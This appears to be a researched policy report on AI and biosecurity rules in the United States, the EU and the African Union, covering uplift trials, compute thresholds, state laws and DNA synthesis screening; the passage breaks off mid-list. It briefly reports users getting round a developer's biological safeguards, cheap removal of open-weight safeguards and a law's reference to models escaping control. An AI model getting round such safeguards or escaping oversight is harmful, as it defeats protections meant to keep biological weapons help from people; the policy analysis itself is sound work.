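# AI and biosecurity policy in the United States, the European Union and the African Union

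## AI, biological risk and the points where rules can act

Biosecurity is the effort to stop people from deliberately making, acquiring or releasing biological agents that cause harm. The related field of biosafety deals with accidents. For decades, biosecurity relied mostly on controlling dangerous pathogens and the laboratories that hold them. AI has added a digital stage before the laboratory. Software can now answer a beginner's questions about experiments and propose DNA and protein sequences that do not occur in nature. Medical researchers want the same abilities for designing vaccines and drugs, so governments are looking for rules that hinder attackers without holding up ordinary research. The United States works mainly through presidential orders and conditions on research money, the European Union through legislation that binds companies, and the African Union through a continental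 strategy that its member states may choose to turn into law.

### Two kinds of model

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks. Examples include the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can explain a technique, draft a plan for an experiment or suggest why one failed. A biological AI model is trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and researchers use it to predict or design biological molecules. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and a more recent one is Evo 2, which generates DNA. The two categories can overlap. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, defines a biological AI model as any model that can meaningfully manipulate large amounts of biological data, which includes some chatbots.

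General-purpose AI models may help more people cause biological harm. Policy writers call this uplift, meaning how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. Biological AI models may extend what experts can do, even to designs that nobody could have worked out by hand. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, warns that AI could also help someone get round the controls on buying materials, and either kind of model might do this.

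The user matters as much as the model. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) expect a lone beginner to gain information but remain short of practical skill, and a specialist to gain speed and breadth. Someone with basic university training may gain more than a complete novice because they can ask sharper questions and spot a bad answer. State laboratories start from a high level and so gain less in relative terms, but a small gain there could matter more.

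Pannu and colleagues point to early signs that language models can operate biological AI models for a user, which would let people use specialist software they could not run themselves. A rule written for only one of these two kinds of model would not address their combined use.

### From training data to the laboratory

A harmful design would have to pass through several stages before it became a physical organism, and a rule can intervene at each of them.

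The first point where rules can act is the data used to train AI models. A rule could require holders of sensitive biological data to withhold it from developers or release it only under conditions. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would sort such data into five tiers for this purpose. Some developers already leave data out voluntarily. The makers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans, but Chan and colleagues report that another team later fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower dataset) with data of the excluded kind and gave it a modest version of the missing ability. Leaving data out therefore helps less if it is easy to find elsewhere.

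During training, a rule could require developers to report what they are building, test it and guard it against theft. To decide which developers to cover, several lawmakers have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (counted in FLOP) used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of units of training data. For a model with ten billion parameters trained on nine trillion letters of DNA, roughly the amount used to train Evo 2, this gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 9 × 10¹² = 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about five times the reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

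Developers can calculate compute before training begins, but it is a crude measure of biological danger. The same number of operations could train a model of crop plants or a model of human viruses, and a small model can be powerful in a narrow field. The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a relatively lightweight model, fine-tuned on detailed genomic data, can be enough to design a virus that infects bacteria. Pannu and colleagues would have evaluators assess capabilities directly before a model goes into use, starting with those that could contribute to a pandemic.

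A developer can permanently lose control of a model when it releases it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can later change the safeguards or close a user's account. It can do neither if it publishes the model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run or alter them. Open weights let researchers inspect the model and use it without depending on a supplier. But in RAND's tests, several open-weight models were comparable in capability to the leading closed ones, and removing their safeguards was cheap and close to trivial (*Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, 2026). A rule on release, such as a duty to test first or to withhold the weights of a model that fails, therefore has to take effect before publication.

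Openness is already common among biological tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. New release rules would not remove existing copies.

Once a model is in use, a rule could require the provider to refuse certain requests, keep records, watch for suspicious patterns or check who the user is. Rules and shared expectations about checking users are called access norms. The strictest form commonly discussed is managed access, which gives a tool only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. These controls also fail at times. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) says that in September 2026 Anthropic, the developer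 of Claude, reported that users had got round its biological safeguards, including those meant to keep out people in certain regions. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm.

The next stage is the order for DNA, which most laboratories buy made-to-order from commercial suppliers. Synthesis screening means checking both the order and the customer for signs of danger. This stage is important because it is where a computer file becomes a physical molecule, whatever model produced the file. Many screening systems look for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, but AI can produce sequences that resemble them less and have the same function. Screening the customer avoids this problem but has others. For example, a laboratory with a benchtop machine can make its own DNA without placing an order.

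The last point where rules can act is the laboratory, which governments have the longest experience regulating. They can license the possession of listed pathogens, require a review before a risky experiment starts, and inspect laboratories. These rules work as well for AI-made designs as for any others, but only if the authorities know about the laboratory.

No stage is secure by itself, so RAND proposes nine overlapping measures. Some of them apply after prevention has failed, by detecting an attack early, responding to it and tracing who was behind it.

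### What experiments have found

How strict the rules on models should be depends on how much the models help, and the most direct measurement of this is for models that their makers have since replaced. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, with no instruction beyond safety and chatbot training. Of the 153, 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions switched off.

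Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

That result rules out less than it seems to. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the outcome. The more detailed measures favoured the language-model group. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of that group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks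 after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. These data best fit a modest benefit and do not fit a very large one, at least for models of that date and users of that kind.

One explanation for the small benefit is tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that people acquire by doing it. Consistent with this, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study of the transcripts by a team from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, offers a second explanation, which is that participants also made errors in planning. The team examined the choice of materials for one task, a step that needs no manual skill. The trial had recorded 56 people in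 the language-model group as choosing correctly, but laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use the right materials with the right method, partly because the models had given wrong advice. Twelve people eventually succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29.

The higher figure is probably generous, since people who planned well may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, it suggests that part of the failure came from the models' answers rather than the participants' lab skills, and models' answers improve over time. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. In a separate SecureBio essay, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing that inexperience is a weak safeguard in any case because the simplest routes to misuse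 need only basic skills.

Computer-based tests show bigger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), novices attempted eight sets of biology problems that can be solved by computer, without living material. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. However, newer models still do not plan laboratory work reliably. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan a common laboratory procedure from start to finish. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the protocol-writing tasks. Given ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 of 50, but a novice would find it hard to tell the good attempts from the bad ones.

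None of this shows how a beginner with a 2026 model would do in a real laboratory. In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work, partly because such trials take so long to run. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports that a trial of this size took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that, if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

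The leading evidence on biological AI models comes from an experiment by specialists. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King and colleagues, 2025), a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to compose complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not people. *Science* published the work in August 2026. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that the team filtered thousands of candidates down to nearly 300, built 285 of them, and obtained 16 working phages, about one in eighteen. Some beat phiX174, a well-studied natural phage, in direct competition, and a mixture of the new phages killed bacteria that had become resistant to phiX174. The result is promising for medicine, and in a commentary in the same journal, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns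 Hopkins University cited it as a reason to require synthesis screening by law.

The novelty of the phages is disputed. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), eukaryote, a blogger with academic training in the subject, compares the method to tuning a language model on 15,000 poems, 134 of them copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then asking for a poem about an ancient mariner. Chan and colleagues likewise cite work that places the viable designs close to known sequences, but they do not think this removes the safety concern. They also note that no published study has validated an AI-designed, novel human pathogen in the laboratory. The experiment shows that experts can get a working genome from such a model when they start from a small, well-understood virus. It leaves open how far the biological models of 2026 could depart from a known template, and whether a general-purpose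 model could guide a less skilled person through the same work.

### What each authority can bind

A government may know which stage it wants to control but lack the legal power to do so. In the United States, an executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where Congress has already given an agency power over them. The 2023 order told the Commerce Department to use an older statute, the Defense Production Act, to collect reports from AI developers. One concern stated in the order was that models could help non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

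A funding condition binds only those who accept the money. Under the White House's screening policy of 5 November 2026, recipients of federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. This gives suppliers that want to sell to them good reason to seek certification, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the policy does not necessarily place duties on developers of AI design tools. Only a statute can impose a general duty. Congress has not passed one that gives an agency broad authority over AI, and the one overarching federal biosecurity regime with enforceable penalties, the Federal Select Agent Program, covers only certain agents and toxins. State legislatures can also bind developers, as California and New York have done.

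A European Union regulation starts as a proposal from the European Commission and has no legal force until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopt it. It then applies directly in all 27 member states, and companies must comply without waiting for a national law. It also binds firms from outside the Union that come within its terms, as many American developers do when they sell there. The AI Act is a regulation in force. Whether it applies to a biological AI model depends on whether its definitions cover the model and whether its exemption for scientific research excludes it.

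The African Union has 55 member states and no general power to legislate for companies. It can draft treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, and adopt strategies, which are only recommendations until a member state acts on them. The legal duties of a developer in Nairobi or Lagos therefore come from Kenyan or Nigerian law.

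## US rules for AI developers: federal testing and state law

For about a year, developers of powerful AI models in the United States had to report to the federal government, with a much lower threshold for biological models. President Trump ended this requirement in January 2025. Federal agencies have since relied on voluntary agreements with the largest companies, while state legislatures have passed the binding rules. California law now imposes duties concerning biological weapons on companies that build leading chatbots, and New York law will do so from January 2027, but university groups that build biological AI models usually have no such duties at this stage.

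### The 2023 order and its lower threshold for biology

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, could be used in many contexts, and could perform well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts obtain CBRN weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such use.

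A company had to describe its training plans, state who held the finished weights and explain how it protected the training and the weights from attack or theft. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, which deliberately look for harmful behaviour in a model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to disclose the results of any tests they had already run on certain dangers, including whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. The reporting section gave the government no power to block a model that did badly in the tests.

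The definition depends on what a model can do, which a company may not know until training ends, so the order set interim thresholds based on training compute. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters theoretically able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report. At that speed, a cluster would reach the biological threshold in about 17 minutes and the general one in about eleven and a half days.

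The order does not explain the gap between the two thresholds. The most likely reason is that biological AI models are small. The DNA model worked out earlier, at about 5.4 × 10²³ operations, is over the biological threshold, but the general threshold is about 185 times higher than that. Lowering the general threshold to 10²³ would have covered the DNA model, but also many ordinary language models with no unusual skill in biology. Also, a chatbot trains mostly on ordinary text and computer code, whereas a DNA model trains only on biological data, so the same number of operations may produce more biological capability in the DNA model.

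The lower threshold also had gaps. It covered only sequence data, although developers also train biological AI models on protein structures and images. Only "companies" had to report on models, whereas companies, individuals and other organisations had to report on computing clusters, so a university or non-profit institute could have argued that it was exempt from reporting on its models. It was also unclear whether the threshold covered models outside the main definition, since few biological models have been trained on broad data or have a wide range of uses. The interim thresholds applied to "any model" above the line, so developers probably did have to report on such models. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but never completed it.

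The reporting duty and both thresholds ended when the order was revoked, and no federal measure since then has included a threshold for biological models. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes the revocation as a sign of a lighter approach to regulation in general.

The order's other provisions on biology mostly assigned tasks to government. The Department of Homeland Security had to report to the president on AI and CBRN threats. The Defense Department had to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science, on how AI could increase or reduce biosecurity risks and on the use of the government's own pathogen data for training. In a letter on extreme AI risks, the Office of Senator Reed (2024) highlighted two further tasks. NIST had to write guidance for evaluating biological and cyber harms,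 and the Department of Energy had to develop tools to check whether a model's outputs could lead to CBRN threats. Revoking the order did not undo work that agencies had already finished, but it removed the instruction to continue.

### Voluntary testing since 2025

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, with a section on biosecurity. The section says that AI could help cure disease but could also give malicious people new ways to make pathogens. Most of its recommendations concern orders for synthetic DNA, and the White House took these up in its screening policy of November 2026. Its only recommendation for AI models is that CAISI, a NIST centre, should build and maintain evaluations of national security risks with security agencies and research institutions. Elsewhere, the plan says that CAISI should evaluate leading models for CBRN and cyber risks in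 partnership with their developers. The plan places no duty on developers and encourages the release of open weights.

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2025). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI.

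The centre's work includes biology under either name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical weapons among the "demonstrable risks" on which the centre's evaluations will focus. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of their systems. It also assesses foreign models, and needs no agreement to do so when the weights are open, as with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. NIST has also given the centre the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which is in some tension with testing the same companies' products.

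Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that the leading AI companies can report the results of their safety evaluations to CAISI, but no federal law requires them to (Pannu 2025, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). She welcomed CAISI's work with those companies on whether language models help people who are planning biological attacks, but said that biological AI models and automated laboratory systems had not received the same scrutiny.

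Some of that work may happen in NIST's AI consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that had grown to about 280 members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that one of the consortium's six new task groups will deal with chemical and biological security. The consortium helps NIST develop ways to measure AI systems, and membership is voluntary.

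The administration's main order on advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns hacking. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order bars interpreting these provisions as creating a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

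The 30-day period was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The National Law Review (2026) notes that NIST, which has traditionally handled AI standards, has only a consultative role in the new scheme, and that many questions about the scheme will not be answered publicly because the tests are classified.

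The June order does not mention biology. A model that gave expert help with virology but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, however dangerous its advice. Nor would a specialised model that designs proteins but cannot write computer code. This may matter less for the largest general-purpose models, which tend to be good at many things. An agency with access to one for cyber tests could also try biological questions, but the order does not instruct anyone to do so.

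On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of the reported commitments is specific to biology, but an auditor could examine a company's biological safeguards if the company included them in its internal controls. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

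A few days later, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House has released little about its work, but its agenda does include biosecurity threats, according to the Hindustan Times, along with risks to water, energy, transport and finance. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure.

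The Force has 120 days to report to the president. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) described the start of its work on 16 October, so the report should arrive around mid-February 2027. The Force has already told AI companies to report incidents, though no statute requires them to comply. According to news reports of its charter, it will consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Under such a law, the government would learn of cases like the breach of biological safeguards that Anthropic reported in September, even if the company did not publish them.

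Democrats in Congress have criticised the Force for its lack of legal authority. Representative Lori Trahan said it had no durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections. The criticism is partly fair, since a task force can only make recommendations. But it could recommend a legal reporting duty, which would restore part of what lapsed in January 2025.

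### State laws with penalties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. All developers of these models have some duties under the law, but "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliated companies, have considerably more.

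Most of these duties refer to "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

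Under an exclusion in the definition that is important for biology, a developer need not count the risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This is much like the comparison in the uplift experiments: if a textbook contains the same answer, the model has added little. However, a developer cannot exclude a risk on the grounds that a rival's chatbot would have given the same help.

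A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of these risks. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The company may leave out details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. This is sensible for biological tests, since a full account of a dangerous answer could itself be dangerous, but outsiders may learn little about how good the tests were.

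Each company, rather than the state, chooses its thresholds for biological capability, and the law requires the company to follow what it has published. Developers can therefore update their tests as models improve, without waiting for the legislature. But a company with a lax framework can comply more easily than one with a demanding framework. The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a company fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or does not follow its own framework. That is a small sum for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might hurt it more.

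California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, and theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury. The case of the scientists who got round Anthropic's biological safeguards would probably not qualify, because nobody is known to have been harmed. The reporting duty therefore gives little early warning of a biological attack, though the wider duty that the Super Intelligence Force is considering could give more. California's statute also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which may bring some problems to light sooner.

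New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act largely follows California's definitions, including the compute and revenue thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk, and most of the duties it imposes are similar to California's. New York allows less time to report an incident than California does, 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred. Its penalties are also higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the large developers.

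Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits starting in 2028. California requires a company to describe its use of outside assessors but does not require an audit, so the company largely judges its own compliance until the attorney general investigates. An auditor can check whether a company ran the biological tests it promised in its framework and acted on the results. Judging whether those were the right tests is harder and requires experts in biological weapons, few of whom work for auditing firms.

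### Why most biological AI models fall outside

A developer could build a biological AI model of real concern and have no duties under the California or New York law. Most such models use too little compute to be covered. The DNA model in the earlier example falls far short of 10²⁶ operations, and neither state adopted a lower threshold for sequence data like the one in the 2023 order.

Even a biological model large enough to exceed the compute threshold might fall outside California's law, which defines a foundation model as having a broad training dataset, general outputs and suitability for a wide range of distinct tasks. A lawyer could argue that a model trained on DNA from every branch of life is broad and has many uses, but another could reply that all of those uses are in biology. No court has had reason to decide, because such models have stayed far below the threshold.

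The revenue threshold excludes others, because universities and non-profit institutes build many of the important biological models, and few of them have annual revenue near the $500 million needed to qualify as large developers. Some large universities do, but they would still have to cross the compute threshold. A pharmaceutical company may have enough revenue and a powerful model for designing molecules, but it would also fall outside the definition unless that model met the other criteria.

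State law reaches biological tools indirectly. If a frontier chatbot operates a biological AI model for a user and so gives expert-level help with a weapon, the chatbot's developer must consider that risk. When a frontier model and other software together cause harm, SB 53 excludes that harm only if the frontier model did not materially contribute to it. The biological tool's developer has no matching duty, even though the tool may have done the most dangerous part of the work. The law does not cover an expert who uses the tool without a chatbot.

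There are good reasons not to regulate most of these models. The great majority help with medicine, agriculture and basic research, and a small laboratory could not easily produce the documents that SB 53 requires of a large company. Compute is also a crude measure of danger, so a lower threshold would sometimes cover the wrong models. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, which will give the legislature regular opportunities to reconsider them. Lowering the threshold only for models trained on biological data would bring back the approach of the 2023 order. A definition based on dangerous capabilities would be more precise, but it would first require agreement on which capabilities count.

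### The dispute over federal pre-emption

A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, a principle called pre-emption. The Trump administration wants Congress to use this power to replace many state AI laws with a single national policy. It argues that companies cannot reasonably follow fifty sets of rules, that the costs hurt small firms most, and that one large state can end up regulating the whole country. Another argument, specific to catastrophic risks, is that defence against biological weapons is a national task and that the federal government has the secret intelligence needed for it.

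Congress has so far declined to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and sought to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous ones. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national law that would spare certain state rules, such as those on child safety, but it did not list rules on catastrophic risk among them.

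An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade either Congress or the courts to override it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft bill from early June 2026 would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily pre-empt certain state laws. It also reports that the Justice Department has intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over the state's algorithmic discrimination law. Because that case is about discrimination, a ruling would not necessarily decide whether California can require frontier model developers to have a safety framework.

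On 5 November, the Justice Department announced a new group that has taken over its earlier AI task force and will coordinate the department's civil lawsuits on AI (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The group will also give guidance on prosecuting unlawful uses of AI and advise on legislation that would promote the technology "without burdensome regulation". It could therefore help prosecute someone who misused a model and also help strike down a state law meant to make such misuse less likely.

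The complaint that developers face fifty sets of rules is weaker for frontier safety than for AI regulation in general, because California and New York use much the same definitions and a large developer can meet many of its duties in both states with one set of documents. The EU AI Act also requires companies that sell in Europe to document how they handle frontier safety risks. The stronger argument for a national law is that states cannot see classified threat assessments or run tests that depend on them. But if a federal law pre-empted the state duties without replacing them, the leading developers would have no binding American rule on biological risk.

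### Voluntary testing or a legal duty

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it can begin at once and change quickly. Agencies and companies can revise a test when a new model makes it too easy, which happens often, whereas a statute might fix a poor test in place for years. Good biological testing also depends on trust, because it combines the company's knowledge of its model with knowledge of weapons that the government will not publish. If officials could use what they learned to impose a fine or delay a release, company lawyers might share as little as possible.

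The largest developers also take some precautions that federal law does not require. The Congressional Research Service describes a governance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026, which covers CBRN risks among others. It also describes a competition that offers up to $50,000 to people who find a general way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Some developers check users' identities before giving them access to sensitive features. These companies have commercial reasons to be careful, since a biological attack traced to their product would be ruinous.

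A voluntary system depends on developers choosing to take part. A company in financial trouble, or one racing to release a model before a competitor, can test less or decline to share its results. The Accord's six signatories are among the richest and most closely watched companies in the world, and many developers of biological AI models are neither. Pannu told Congress that these developers often release more capable models without basic safety assessments, which she said would be unacceptable elsewhere in the life sciences. In 2024 an international group of such developers signed a statement, Responsible AI x Biodesign, that includes voluntary commitments on evaluation and risk reduction, but no regulator enforces it.

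Anthropic has argued for legal duties on developers of the strongest models, including itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. Anthropic's support suggests that at least one major developer considers these duties workable, but it doesn't prove that they are well designed, because a large company may find them easier to bear than a new competitor would.

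Pannu's own proposal focuses on the models that the state laws miss. The first of her five recommendations to Congress was to give CAISI the authority to define the narrow group of biological AI models that pose risks to society. The centre would draw up a list of capabilities of concern and revise it at least every six months. It would also develop methods for evaluating biological models before development and again before release, with the results linked to standards for reducing risk. For example, the standards might require the developer of a model that could reliably design many kinds of working viruses to keep its weights and code private. Models without capabilities of concern would be exempt from the extra oversight.

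Her second recommendation was money and staff for CAISI to track the benefits and risks of language models, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and laboratory robots. Her other three were controls on a small amount of sensitive pathogen data, biosafety rules that cover AI-made designs, and a law on synthesis screening. She argued that the biosafety rules need attention because the existing guidelines assume that a researcher deliberately chooses each genetic change, whereas an AI model's design may include changes that nobody specifically intended. The White House later issued research policies, in July and November 2026, that address parts of these recommendations, but only through conditions on funding, not the legislation she wanted.

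The main difficulty with Pannu's plan, as she acknowledges, is that experts do not yet agree on which biological capabilities are dangerous enough to regulate or how to test for them. She argues that Congress should therefore give an agency the power and money to find out and to keep its answers up to date. An opponent of regulation could argue instead that a legal duty is premature, since developers would not know what they had to do. Pannu's approach seems better, provided that the agency can recruit people with the right expertise and starts with a short list of capabilities, since a long one would burden many laboratories on weak evidence.

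The power to define regulated models would also turn CAISI from a partner to industry into something closer to a regulator, with the loss of trust that defenders of voluntary testing fear. Congress could reduce the problem by having one body develop the tests and another enforce the rules.

Bills before Congress have been more modest. The Senate's S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and includes provisions to guard against unintended use of AI in developing chemical, biological and radiological threats. Draft text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the Commerce Department establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST within 60 days of enactment. A future administration would find it harder to close or redirect a testing centre established by law, and the present centre has had three names in three years. Neither bill has become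 law, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Some critics of the current rules claim that export controls, one set of binding federal requirements, already hinder safety testing. US regulations restrict the transfer of certain technical information about producing listed pathogens and toxins. Showing this information to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country and may need a licence. A biological safety test is designed to find out whether a model will produce such information. If it does, the company may have to keep the results from some of its own engineers or from an outside evaluator with foreign staff. A cautious company might therefore test less thoroughly or write vaguer reports.

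The claim is plausible, but its importance is hard to judge because companies rarely disclose the tests they decided not to run. The export controls do not apply to published information, and whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the subject and the country. A narrow remedy would be a standing authorisation for approved testers who keep the results secure. The Commerce Department could provide much of this, since it contains both the bureau that administers the controls and the NIST centre that tests the models. Abolishing the controls would go too far, because they are also meant to keep weapons knowledge from people who want to use it.

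## US rules tied to research funding: high-risk experiments and synthetic DNA

Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025, led to two sets of conditions on federal funding for biologists. A policy of 20 July 2026 limits the experiments that funded researchers may do, and a policy of 5 November 2026 limits where they may buy synthetic DNA. Both apply mainly after the design stage, when someone wants to turn a design into a physical molecule or organism, and neither sets safety standards for AI models.

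### What the 2025 order required

The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to produce lasting rules. According to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, OSTP had 120 days to "revise or replace" the previous administration's policy on research with dangerous pathogens, and 180 days to develop a strategy for similar research that receives no federal money. The order also called for comprehensive, scalable and verifiable screening of synthetic DNA. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists from universities, industry and government, strongly supported that aim.

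OSTP replaced the research policy more than ten months after its early September 2025 deadline. The screening policy was 15 months overdue, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that also works on biological threats. The July research policy leaves work that receives no federal money to a working group of several agencies. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the country would take a new statute.

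### Dangerous gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. Much of it is harmless, as when biologists gave bacteria the ability to make human insulin. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) singles out a dangerous kind and prohibits federal funding for it. To fall into this category, research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes with a biological agent:

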